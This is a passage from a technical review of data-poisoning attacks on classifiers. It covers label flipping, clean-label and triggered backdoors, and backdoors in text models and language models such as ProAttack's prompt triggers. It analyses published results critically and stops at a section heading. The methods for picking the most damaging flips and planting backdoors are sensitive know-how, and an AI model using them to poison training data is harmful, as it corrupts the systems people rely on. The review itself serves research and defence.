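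When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks also fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the randomised share. This showed that such networks have enough capacity to fit any number of flipped labels, but not that they always perform badly on test data after doing so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly notes that the original result does not show that deep networks cannot generalise. The small Inception network scored about 86% on test images after training on the true labels, with the same settings under which it had memorised random ones.

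The share of random flips that an ideal learner can tolerate depends on the number of classes. With c classes and wrong labels spread evenly over the other c − 1, the true label remains the most common until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c. This limit is 90% for ten classes, and *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) gives it as 99.9% for ImageNet. The fully random CIFAR-10 labels are exactly at the limit, because a random label is correct one time in ten.

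In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) gave every MNIST training image an incorrect label. The network's test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. Its predictions still contained information about the true class, because the network had in effect learned which digit each image was not.

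With milder corruption, networks often learn the consistent patterns first and fit the wrong labels later. Recent results suggest that stopping training early, which might therefore limit the damage, is not a dependable remedy. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the reverse order on arithmetic tasks, and also on MNIST, when each update used the entire training set. It attributes this to wrong labels producing a larger training signal per example, as the flipped email label did in the spam filter. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026), some of the deeper networks trained on cat and dog pictures with randomised labels reached their lowest test error only after memorising all of those labels.

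Discouraging memorisation directly may work better. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) added a penalty for memorisation while training on ImageNet with 10% wrong labels. The penalty lowered the network's accuracy on the wrong labels but left it high on the correct ones, and test accuracy peaked at a setting that had both effects.

### A comparison on digits and clothing

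Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared how three kinds of model performed under random label flips. They took 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of two datasets, MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (ten types of clothing). They gave a random wrong label to each image in a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the whole training set, then retrained each model. They left the test labels correct. This table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

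| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

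An ideal learner would lose no accuracy at any of these rates, which are far below the 90% limit for ten classes. The losses therefore come from the models and the limited data, and their pattern is consistent with the mechanisms above. The two linear models deteriorated noticeably, while the forest barely changed because its predictions combine the votes of 100 trees, which limits the effect of each flip. The linear models probably also had enough parameters to fit some of the flips. Logistic regression on these images has 7,850 parameters, almost as many as there were training images.

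The smaller differences in the table mean little, because Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed. The forest on Fashion-MNIST seems to do better with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%, but the gap is only ten test images out of 2,000. Logistic regression on MNIST classified 141 fewer images correctly at the highest flip rate, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Khan and Abusaqer also caution that the forest's stability here doesn't make it robust to poisoning in general. When they planted a backdoor in the MNIST data, with a white square as the trigger and 0 as the target class, the forest assigned class 0 to every stamped test image from another class.

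### Forty-eight trucks

A few flips can affect a large share of a rare class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) reports an extreme case, using about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84.4% are cars and 2.7% are trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the whole set, as cars and trained a small neural network on the result. The network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the flips.

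The training data contained about 182 trucks, so the attacker flipped 26% of the class. For a choice between truck and car, the formula gives a new threshold of 0.5/0.74, or about 0.68. An ideal learner would switch a recording from "truck" to "car" only if its true probability of being a truck was between 0.50 and 0.68. This shift could explain the result only if almost every truck fell within that range, which seems very unlikely. The formula predicts a complete loss of the class only when the attacker flips half of it, or 91 trucks.

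Limited data could explain some of the gap, but the baseline, a clean network, was only 3.2 points more accurate than a model that called every recording a car, which would be right 84.4% of the time. Dahme also reports that the clean network called approximately 0% of trucks cars. If it classified those trucks correctly, misclassifying 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, yet accuracy did not change. Gains on other vehicles may have cancelled the loss, or the clean network may have mistaken trucks for something else, such as buses.

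A third possibility is that the clean network already classified most trucks as cars and the reported 0% is a mistake. Two other results in the paper would fit this explanation. The share of trucks classified as cars stayed at about 95% when the number of flips doubled from 48 to 96 and then to 192, as one would expect if the flips had little left to change. (It is unclear how 192 trucks could be flipped, since the training set had only about 182.) When Dahme also stamped a small patch on the 48 relabelled spectrograms, the images of sound that the network takes as input, the network classified 94.87% of test trucks as cars whether or not they had the patch. The clean network's full confusion matrix, which would show how it classified each type of vehicle, could settle the matter, but the paper does not include it.

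Dahme offers a different explanation, that too few correctly labelled trucks remained for the network to represent the class coherently. But about 134 remained, and if the same proportion of every class went into training, the network had only about 154 bicycles to learn from even before the attack. The contradictory labels may have mattered more than the missing trucks. Deleting the 48 recordings instead of relabelling them would test this. Dahme acknowledges that the small size of the class partly explains the high success rate.

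The paper's other main claim is a limit on how much such an attack can reduce overall accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by how common the classes are. If an attack damages only a class that makes up a share β of the test set, overall accuracy can't fall by more than β, even if the model gets every member of that class wrong. For trucks, the limit is 2.7 points. The limit holds for any type of model, and it explains why an owner who watches only overall accuracy could miss the complete failure of a rare class.

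Dahme calls such attacks "provably invisible" to accuracy monitoring, but that doesn't follow, because a small loss can still be measurable. The figure of 94.87% corresponds to 37 of 39 test trucks, which suggests a test set of about 1,440 recordings. Sampling error on that many recordings is roughly 0.9 points, so a drop of 2.6 points would be about three times as large. Flips can also cause errors in other classes, which the bound doesn't limit.

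## How plausible labels move the decision boundary

Most flips drawn at random from a class have no effect on the boundary. In the example with two overlapping classes, flipping 40% of class 1 moved the ideal boundary from 0 to 0.80, but only the flips between those two points mattered. The learner already predicted class 0 to the left of 0, and class 1 kept its majority to the right of 0.80. An attacker who flips only the inputs in between therefore needs far fewer flips, and many of the new labels will look reasonable because those inputs are among the hardest to classify.

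### Tying the vote between two classes

Let f₀(x) and f₁(x) be the densities of the two classes, which show how common each value of x is within a class. Each class supplies half of the data, so at a point x the labels 0 and 1 occur in the amounts f₀(x)/2 and f₁(x)/2. If the attacker relabels an amount δ(x) of class 1 as class 0, the vote is tied when

f₁(x)/2 − δ(x) = f₀(x)/2 + δ(x), or δ(x) = (f₁(x) − f₀(x))/4.

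The range from 0 to 0.80 contains 26.39% of class 1 and 12.31% of class 0. The attacker must flip a share of labels equal to a quarter of the integral of f₁ − f₀ over that range, which is (0.2639 − 0.1231)/4, or about 3.5% of the whole set. Random flips needed 20% to put the boundary in the same place. The attacker flips almost no labels near 0, where the vote is already close, but flips 40% of class 1 labels near 0.80.

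Overall error again rises by seven percentage points, to 22.9%, so each flipped label adds two errors. An attacker cannot do better than this against an ideal learner, because changing its prediction in any region requires flipping a number of labels equal to half the majority class's lead there.

The calculation assumes that the attacker knows both densities and that the learner has unlimited data and follows the majority of labels at every point. The flips also produce only a tie, so the attacker needs slightly more of them to win a majority. With limited data, a vote among 25 neighbours close to x = 0.4 would go to class 0 half the time after these flips, compared with about 80% after the random flips. Relabelling every class 1 example between 0 and 0.80 would make the vote there always go to class 0, but would require flipping 13.2% of all labels.

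Whether the new labels are plausible depends on the threshold for including a label in A(x). At x = 0.80, the true probability of class 0 is still 16.7%. If annotators' answers matched the true probabilities, a threshold of 10% would allow the label 0 up to x = 1.10. An attacker restricted to plausible flips could therefore push the boundary no further than 1.10, which would require flipping 6.0% of all labels and would raise the error to 27.9%. A threshold of 50% would rule out all of these flips.

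### Why a linear model responds differently

LDA is a linear model, so it fits one boundary to all the data instead of choosing the majority label at each point. The boundary depends only on the labelled groups' means, shared covariance and sizes, so it matters little where in class 1 the flips fall. This table compares this boundary with the ideal learner's.

| Class 1 labels flipped | Share of all labels | Ideal boundary | LDA boundary |
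|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% of the class | 20% | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| Random, 7% of the class | 3.5% | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Only between 0 and 0.80 | 3.5% | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Concentrating the flips moves the ideal boundary ten times as far but gains the attacker nothing against LDA, whose error rises only from 15.9% to 16.1%. Logistic regression behaves much like LDA, with a boundary at about 0.16. Changing a label from 1 to 0 lowers t − p by 1 wherever the example lies, but the effect on the weight is that change multiplied by x, so flipping labels near x = 0 has little effect on the weight.

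Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, found a similar pattern with injected examples. Their method, pGAN, trains a generator to produce poisoned examples that damage a classifier while still resembling genuine members of the class whose label they carry. A parameter α sets the weight given to this resemblance. They first attacked logistic regression on two slightly overlapping, normally distributed classes, adding eight poisoned points to 40 genuine ones. With α = 0, the generator placed its points far from both the overlap and the genuine class, and the attack was very effective. When the points had to look genuine, the generator placed them closer to the overlap, and the attack had very little effect. The authors note that the result would be significantly different for a non-linear classifier.

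### Choosing a nearby class or nearby examples

An attacker with more than two classes available can look for a pair that the model already represents similarly. The nearest-centre rule in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* finds such a pair in the model's feature space, its internal representation of the inputs, and suits cases where participants hold similar data. When their data differ, one participant's examples represent the whole feature space poorly, so the attacker tries each candidate label on the victim class and picks the one that produces the smallest gradient. Under cross-entropy loss, this is usually the candidate label to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

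The survey's reason for the choice is that the model should learn to confuse nearby classes more easily. The two-class example suggests another reason for an attacker who cares only about errors on the victim class. Flipping 3.5% of the labels moves the boundary to 0.80 and creates new class 1 errors equal to 13.2% of the whole set, or about 3.75 errors per flip. Errors on class 0 fall at the same time, so overall error rises by only two per flip. If the classes did not overlap, the attacker would have to flip half of the labels in any region to take it over, and would get only two class 1 errors per flip.

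Muñoz-González and colleagues also compared pGAN with a label-flipping attack on a neural network trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. The flipping attack averaged the training examples in one class and flipped the labels of the examples in the other class that lay closest to that average. The researchers found pGAN more effective. The flips made the network mistake 3s for 5s and 5s for 3s, while pGAN caused mainly one of these errors, which gave the attacker more control. At its most damaging setting, pGAN raised test error from 2.5% to more than 12%, but that required replacing 40% of the training set, or 80% of the 5s.

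This is weak evidence about plausible flips. The pGAN attacker creates new images, which a label flipper can't do. The experiment also filtered out unusual examples before training. Muñoz-González and colleagues chose nearby flips to give label flipping a fairer chance against that filter, and they expect unrestricted flipping to beat pGAN without a defence. The 5 closest to an average 3 may still be a clear 5, so closeness to the other class doesn't make the new label acceptable. Some of the pGAN images labelled "5" look like 3s.

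The clothing images in the same study are closer to the ambiguous case. The generated "ankle boots" look like high-topped sneakers or low-topped boots, and the authors found some of the genuine photographs hard to assign to either class. Yet pGAN did less damage here than on the digits, where the classifier trained on clean data made fewer errors than the 4.75% it made on clothing. The authors concluded that the separation between two classes is not enough to predict how easily an attacker can poison them.

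### Correct labels on altered images

If the attacker leaves the labels alone, the damage has to come from the inputs. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced the feature collision, which aims to make a model misclassify one chosen test image, the target t. The attacker starts with an ordinary image b from another class and computes the poisoned image

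p = argminₓ ‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where g(x) is the network's representation of x just before its final layer. The left-hand term brings the poisoned image close to the target in feature space. The right-hand term keeps it close to b in appearance, so a person still gives it b's label, and β sets the balance between the two.

The attack works best on transfer learning, in which a developer keeps an existing network's layers fixed and trains only a new final layer. Training must then put p on b's side of the boundary, and the target is so close to p that it usually ends up there too. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes the same effect with several poisoned frog images around a target aeroplane image, where the boundary shifts to include both the frogs and the aeroplane.

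Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier of dogs and fish with a single poisoned image, repeating the experiment with 1,099 different targets. Every attack succeeded. The final layer's boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, but accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. They caution that a perfect success rate is not generally possible. The final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

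When the victim trains all the layers, the boundary in the final layer hardly turns. Shafahi and colleagues found that the network instead changes its early layers, so that the poisoned frog's representation moves back among the other frogs and the target stays where it was. They then used about 50 poisoned images and blended a faint copy of the target into each, which raised the success rate to up to 60%. The final layer's boundary still barely moved, but if the target image changes class, the decision boundary in input space has changed, because the network represents images differently.

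### Backdoors with correct labels

Putting a trigger on correctly labelled images is not usually enough to create a backdoor. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. Even when they added the trigger to a quarter of the target class (1,250 images), the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model could recognise a bird from its ordinary features, so it could fit the labels without learning the trigger.

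Adding a trigger term to logistic regression shows why. Let z = w·x + b + v·s, where s is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and let class 1 be the target. Each marked image changes v in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the target class. If the model already gives a clear bird a probability of 0.99, the change is proportional to 0.01. If the bird is so hard to recognise that the model gives it only 0.10, the change is proportional to 0.90, which is 90 times as large.

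Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative model to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, added a small disturbance designed to mislead a separately trained classifier. They kept both changes small enough that every image they inspected still fitted its label. When the second method altered only 75 images (0.15% of the whole set), the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

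In the simple model, the boundary for ordinary images stays at w·x + b = 0, but the boundary for images with the trigger moves to w·x + b = −v. Once v is large enough, almost every marked image falls on the target class's side. Tsipras and colleagues observed much the same in their networks, where accuracy on unmarked images did not visibly change. When they marked every training image in the target class, however, the network relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every image in that class that lacked it.

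Making the images harder helps the attack only up to a point. When the researchers added heavy random noise, the attack became ineffective. They suggest that the network learns only a weak link to the trigger from an image with no recognisable features, and that this link cannot outweigh the clear features of a real photograph later.

### MetaPoison and the choice of target

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) searched directly for image changes that would make a newly trained network misclassify the target, instead of using feature collision. The method simulates two training steps on the poisoned data, measures how close the target is to being misclassified, and adjusts the poisoned images to bring it closer. It repeats this over 24 networks at different stages of training, so that the images do not depend on one network's parameters. With 1% of the training set altered,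 the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time on networks trained from scratch, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the dog-and-bird version of this test.

Visualizations of the network's feature space showed that training on the poisoned images moved the target towards the poisoned class and across the boundary, although the poisoned images did not gather around the target. The effect was mostly local. When Huang and colleagues tried to cause errors on test images in general, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points.

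They also tested all 100 combinations of poisoned class and target class in CIFAR-10, including the ten where the classes are the same and success is trivial. The attack could succeed for every pair. Trucks were the hardest target and the least effective poison, while frogs were the easiest target. However, the attack altered a large share of the training data. The researchers used a tenth of the dataset and altered 10% of that subset, which is as many images as the subset contains of one class. They trained only ten networks per pair, covering five targets, so small differences between pairs mean little.

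Success varied widely between individual target images, even within one class, and Huang and colleagues conclude that it depends more on the image than on the pair of classes. This suggests that class-level distances are a poor guide when the attacker wants a single image misclassified. The finding is compatible with the federated rule of choosing the nearest class, because the federated attack changes labels and aims at a whole class.

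### Does plausibility cost more examples?

Plausible flips near the boundary can need fewer changes than random ones, but text backdoors seem to need more poisoned examples when the labels are plausible. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* compared correct and wrong labels in attacks that plant a rare word as the trigger, and found that correct labels typically required eight to ten times as many poisoned examples. On SST-2, a set of film-review extracts marked positive or negative, attacks with wrong labels reached 100% success with fewer than 300 poisoned examples, while those with correct labels needed almost 3,000. On Enron, a collection of emails used to train spam filters, the correct-label attack needed more than 10,000, and the filter's accuracy on ordinary emails fell from 99.4% to 52.5%.

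The attack needs this many poisoned examples largely because they are easy to classify. The paper's improved attack replaces a word or two so that a classifier mislabels the text (for example, changing "extravagant confidence" to "extreme confidence"), then adds the trigger and keeps the correct label. This cut the number of examples needed to as little as a fifth, for the same reason that harder images helped Tsipras and colleagues.

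Help Net Security's news report *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* (2026) gives a much smaller number, describing an attack called ProAttack that in some cases needed only six poisoned samples. Zhao, Wen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023), and NTU's *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) refers to a 2025 journal article about it.

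ProAttack targets classifiers that receive each text together with a prompt, such as a question about the text's sentiment. The attacker rewords the prompt on some training examples of the target class and leaves every label correct. The model learns to associate that wording with the target class, so the attacker can later attach the same prompt to other texts to get the target label.

The six-example results come from training sets of only 32 to 96 texts. This table compares them with results from the other experiments and gives poisoned examples as a share of the whole training set.

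| Attack and data | Training examples | Poisoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, wrong labels, SST-2 | 60,614 | Under 300 | Under 0.5% |
| Rare word, correct labels, SST-2 | 60,614 | Almost 3,000 | About 5% |
| ProAttack, correct labels, SST-2 | 6,920 | 1,000 | 14.5% |
| ProAttack, correct labels, small SST-2 sample | 32 | 6 | 18.8% |

In the smallest of these sets, six examples are 37.5% of the target class. ProAttack therefore used a larger share of poisoned examples than the rare-word attacks, although the 1,000 examples were the number Zhao and colleagues chose for their main test, not the minimum that would have worked. Six examples were also not always enough. With GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the attack's success rate was above 95% on four of five datasets but only 63.8% on MR, a set of film reviews that the paper's text wrongly lists among the successes.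 The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary SST-2 texts was 75.6%, compared with 82.9% for a clean model trained with prompts.

ProAttack cannot refute the eight-to-tenfold increase in poisoned examples, because the training sets, models and triggers all differ, and a whole prompt is probably easier to learn than one rare word. Zhao and colleagues compared ProAttack's success rates and accuracy with those of attacks that change labels, but they did not compare how many poisoned examples each needs. A direct test would use the same prompts and training set with correct and incorrect labels, and count the poisoned examples required in each case.

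It would also need to check what the model had learned. *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024) found that parts of ProAttack's prompt, or similar prompts, could also set off the backdoor. If the model learns only a loose association with a style of prompt from six examples, an attacker may need more examples to create a trigger that nobody sets off by accident.

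## Random flips and chosen flips

In the example with two overlapping classes, flipping a chosen 3.5% of the labels moved the ideal boundary as far as flipping 20% at random. That attacker knew exactly where the classes overlapped and how the learner would respond. With a real dataset, an attacker has to search for the most damaging flips, and the search quickly becomes too large to complete.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

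Let y be the true labels of n training examples and y′ the labels after the attack. An attacker who wants to raise overall error has to

maximise L(w(y′)) over y′, where w(y′) = argmin_w Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, y′ᵢ),

while changing at most εn labels. Here w stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the training loss on one example, and L is the average loss on separate, correctly labelled data. One optimisation sits inside the other. For every set of flips that the attacker considers, the model must be retrained on the corrupted labels before the attacker can measure the damage.

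*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) states the problem in this form and calls an exact solution intractable. Even with 100 examples in two classes, there are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 labels to flip. An attacker who could train a million models a second would need about 17 million years to try them all. With ten classes, each flipped label has nine possible wrong values, so the count rises to about 6.5 × 10³⁹.

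Restricting the attacker to plausible labels makes the search much easier. If only five of the 100 examples have a second acceptable label, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of labels, and the attacker can test every one. But the best of those 32 can't do more damage than the best unrestricted set of 20 flips, and it may do much less.

### Shortcuts

Some selection rules need no search. Random selection picks examples at random. Nearest-first selection flips the examples closest to the decision boundary of a model trained on clean labels, and farthest-first selection flips those farthest from it.

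Paudice and colleagues use a greedy search instead. Their attack flips each label in turn, retrains the model, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on a separate validation set. It then repeats this with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples takes 100 + 99 + … + 81 = 1,810 training runs. The search can miss flips that do little damage alone but a lot together.

Paudice and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier trained on 100 examples, averaging over ten random splits of each dataset. With 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate rose by a factor of 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on the Spambase email dataset. They did not test random flips, so these figures don't show how much of the damage came from choosing which labels to flip. The attacker also knew the training data, the features and the learning algorithm,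 which they acknowledge is unrealistic but useful for studying the worst case.

*Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) describes an earlier shortcut for attacking support vector machines (SVMs). The attack generates many candidate sets of flips, trains an SVM on each, and keeps the set that causes the most errors. It favours flipping examples that an SVM trained on the original labels classifies reliably, because the retrained boundary is likely to move towards them. It also draws a random line through the data and favours flipping positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other, which tends to rotate the boundary.

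Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), treated choosing flips as an optimisation problem. Their method looks for labels that the original SVM fits badly but a retrained one would fit well. It first allows each label to be flipped by a fraction, and alternates between adjusting the SVM and adjusting the fractions. It then fully flips the labels with the largest fractions.

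The SVM's hinge loss makes this method more likely to flip examples that the clean SVM scores highly on the correct side of the boundary, provided that a new SVM could fit their flipped labels together. If the clean SVM gives an example a score of m on the correct side, flipping its label produces a loss of 1 + m. The loss after the flip is therefore 1 for an example on the boundary and 4 for an example with a score of 3.

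### Chosen flips against random ones

*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, a journal study submitted in 2014 by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, revised both attacks and added two more. The revised 2011 attack looks for flips that rotate the boundary the most, instead of measuring errors directly. The paper's formula maximises the cosine of the angle of rotation, which would keep the boundary as still as possible, so this must be a mistake. One new attack treats labels as continuous numbers, adjusts them in the direction that raises the error, and converts them into flips one at a time. The other, called correlated clusters, builds several sets of flips in parallel by testing random changes and keeping the most damaging ones.

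They first tried the attacks on two artificial datasets, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a curved boundary. Each dataset had 800 test examples and 200 training examples, and the attacker could flip 20 of the training labels. The SVMs were either linear or used a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows a curved boundary by giving nearby training examples the most influence on each prediction. This table shows the test error.

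| Choice of flips | Linear SVM, straight boundary | RBF SVM, straight boundary | RBF SVM, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Random | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.9% |
| Nearest-first | 4.1% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Farthest-first | 4.9% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Revised 2011 attack | 5.1% | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Revised 2012 attack | 4.9% | 10.4% | 14.6% |
| Continuous labels | 8.0% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
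| Correlated clusters | 10.0% | 11.9% | 21.8% |

This comparison favours random flips, because the researchers kept the most damaging of ten draws. Even so, every optimised attack did more damage than random flips against the RBF SVMs. Against the linear SVM, two of the four attacks did slightly less damage than random flips. Small gaps are unreliable with 800 test examples, and the difference between nearest-first and farthest-first in that column is only six errors.

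The largest increase, from 2.5% to 21.8%, amounts to almost two new errors per flipped label. An attacker could cause at most two per flipped label against an ideal learner with unlimited data.

Xiao and colleagues then tested five real datasets, with 500 training and 500 test examples from each. With 20% of labels flipped, the optimised attacks pushed the error rate close to 50%, while random, nearest-first and farthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. The correlated clusters attack did particularly well but took much longer to compute. On two of the datasets, the revised 2011 and 2012 attacks achieved similar results with much less computation.

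These attackers also had full knowledge of the training data and the SVM. Goldblum and colleagues describe a 2017 attack, based on a similar optimisation, that worked against several types of linear model that the attacker could not inspect. This makes the threat more realistic, but it doesn't show how much damage an attacker with little of the training data could do.

### Near the boundary or far from it?

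The most damaging examples to flip against a linear model can be the least useful against a more flexible one. Suppose the two classes are again centred at −1 and +1, and the attacker flips an equal share of each, so the linear boundary stays at 0 by symmetry. With labels written as y = −1 and y = +1, the model predicts class 1 to the right of 0 if the average of yx is positive, and to the left if it is negative.

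On clean data the average is 1. Flipping the label of a correctly placed example subtracts 2|x| from the total, so a flip at x = 3 has ten times the effect of a flip at x = 0.3. An attacker who starts with the examples farthest from the boundary can reduce the average to zero by flipping 21.1% of the labels, those of class 1 examples above 1.80 and class 0 examples below −1.80. Slightly more flips reverse the model's predictions and raise its error from 15.9% to 84.1%. To reduce the average to zero with random flips, the attacker would need to flip 50% of the labels, or about 58% if they started with the correctly placed examples nearest the boundary instead.

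This calculation applies to logistic regression, linear SVMs and LDA. In each case, the loss or the class averages give distant examples more influence.

Given the same 21.1% of flips, an ideal learner instead predicts the wrong class beyond 1.80 in each direction but makes its usual predictions in between. Its error rises to 36.7%, which is about one new error per flip. The attacker would have got two per flip from tied votes near the boundary. Flipping labels far from the overlap is less efficient because almost every example there belongs to one class, and flipping all of them wastes about half the flips.

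The SVM results partly fit this account. Farthest-first flips were fairly effective against linear SVMs on the real datasets but had little effect on SVMs with an RBF kernel. Xiao and colleagues conclude that distant flips may not generally affect non-linear SVMs. In the artificial datasets, the farthest examples probably also lay at the edges of the data, with few test examples near them.

An RBF kernel limits how much any single example can affect a prediction, and researchers had recommended such kernels as protection against corrupted training data. In these experiments, the kernels gave no protection against chosen flips. Xiao and colleagues suggest that carefully placed flips can bend a curved boundary more easily than move a straight one. In combination, flips can therefore do considerable damage even if each has only a local effect.

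### BadLabel and deep networks

The greedy attack would be far too slow for a deep network. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with nine possible wrong labels, so choosing a single flip would require 450,000 training runs. *BadLabel* instead trains one network on the clean data for 120 rounds. In each round, it measures how poorly every possible label fits the network's prediction for every image, and adds the results to a running score. After training, the attacker flips the labels of the images with the most extreme scores, giving each image the label that fit the network's predictions worst.

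This method solves a simpler problem than the nested one. It looks for labels with a high loss under networks trained on clean data, but does not check how a network trained on the flipped labels would perform, so it is not guaranteed to find the most damaging set.

It tends to select images far from the class boundaries, and the flips form clusters. The paper compares these flips with random flips and with instance-dependent noise, which concentrates wrong labels near the boundaries. The table gives final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and for DivideMix, a training method designed to cope with wrong labels.

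| Share flipped | Ordinary, near boundary | Ordinary, random | Ordinary, BadLabel | DivideMix, random | DivideMix, BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2% | 82.6% | 75.3% | 96.0% | 82.1% |
| 40% | 74.1% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 94.7% | 57.7% |
| 60% | 52.2% | 41.4% | 35.7% | 94.6% | 16.2% |
| 80% | 28.0% | 17.2% | 13.4% | 81.6% | 6.1% |

Chosen flips lower the ordinary network's accuracy by four to nine points more than random flips do. The choice matters much more against DivideMix. With 60% of the labels flipped, DivideMix almost completely overcomes random flips, but under BadLabel it does little better than guessing.

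Clustering is a likely explanation. If 60% of labels are flipped at random, about 40% of the labels in any group of similar images are still correct, while each of the nine wrong classes has less than 7%. A method that finds the most common label in each group can recover the true one. If the attacker instead gives most images in a group the same wrong label, that label becomes the most common, and the network learns it as a genuine pattern. In the BadLabel experiments, networks fitted many of the wrong labels before the correct ones.

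This may also explain why distant flips harmed these networks but hardly affected the RBF SVMs. Farthest-first selection takes the most extreme examples, regardless of whether their flips reinforce one another. The two types of noise in the table also differ in the wrong labels they assign, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

BadLabel does not harm every method at every flip rate, although the paper's summary says it significantly degrades all those tested. ProMix, another method for training with wrong labels, reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when BadLabel flipped 20% of the labels, compared with 97.3% under random flips. Its accuracy fell to 44.1% when BadLabel flipped 40%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a third method, RoG, was more accurate when BadLabel flipped 20% of the labels (70.6%) than when the same share was flipped at random (66.7%).

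### Choosing new flips at every step

An attacker who takes part in training can choose flips based on the current model, instead of predicting the outcome of the whole training run. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use this approach against logistic regression. At each step, honest labels would move the parameters in a direction Δ. The attacker controls some of the examples and flips those labels that most reduce progress in that direction.

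With two classes, changing an example's label from 1 to 0 changes its contribution to the update by −x, whatever the model currently predicts. The flip therefore reduces progress along Δ in proportion to Δ·x, which is large when x is long and points in the same direction as Δ. Changing a label from 0 to 1 helps the attacker when Δ·x is negative. The attacker calculates these values for every example under their control and makes the most harmful flips, up to the allowed number. With more than two classes, the attacker first finds the most harmful label for each example and then ranks the examples in the same way.

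This choice is exactly optimal for a single step if the server averages the contributions. It may not be optimal over all of training, since a flip that does less harm now could lead to more harm later. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the search for a globally optimal attack to future work.

The formula also helps explain why wider access helps an attacker more than a larger local budget. In the example of 1,000 emails, 30 flips could be 30% of a pool of 100 or 5% of a pool of 600. Suppose the gains from flipping follow a normal distribution centred at zero. An attacker who chooses the 30 most damaging flips from the pool of 600 would then do about 1.8 times as much damage, on average, as one who chooses them from the pool of 100.

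In tests with two classes, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that an overall budget of 0.1% lowered accuracy by around 6%, and that a budget of up to 25% could reduce accuracy to chance. These budgets apply to each training step separately, and the attacker can choose different examples at each step, so the share of labels flipped at least once may be considerably larger than the budget.

They also tested logistic regression and a small neural network on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, averaging over six runs. Chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips. This advantage can shrink if the inputs are not scaled to the same length, because a few long inputs then dominate the ranking regardless of their direction.

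The researchers also compared their method with Little-is-Enough, an attack that sends fabricated updates, to see how closely label flips could match it. In Little-is-Enough, malicious participants take the average honest update and shift every value by three standard deviations in the opposite direction. The server used one of two rules intended to resist such attacks. The first takes the median of the submitted values for each parameter, and the second discards the highest and lowest 10% before averaging.

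El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi designed their label-flipping attack for plain averaging, but it did almost as much damage as Little-is-Enough under both rules. This is striking because the attacker cannot alter inputs or write updates directly. The comparison is limited, however, because the 5% to 45% that was corrupted referred to labels in the label-flipping attack and to participants in Little-is-Enough. Also, a rule that discards the highest and lowest 10% of values cannot remove every malicious update when more than 10% of participants send similar malicious values.

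### Flips that plant a backdoor

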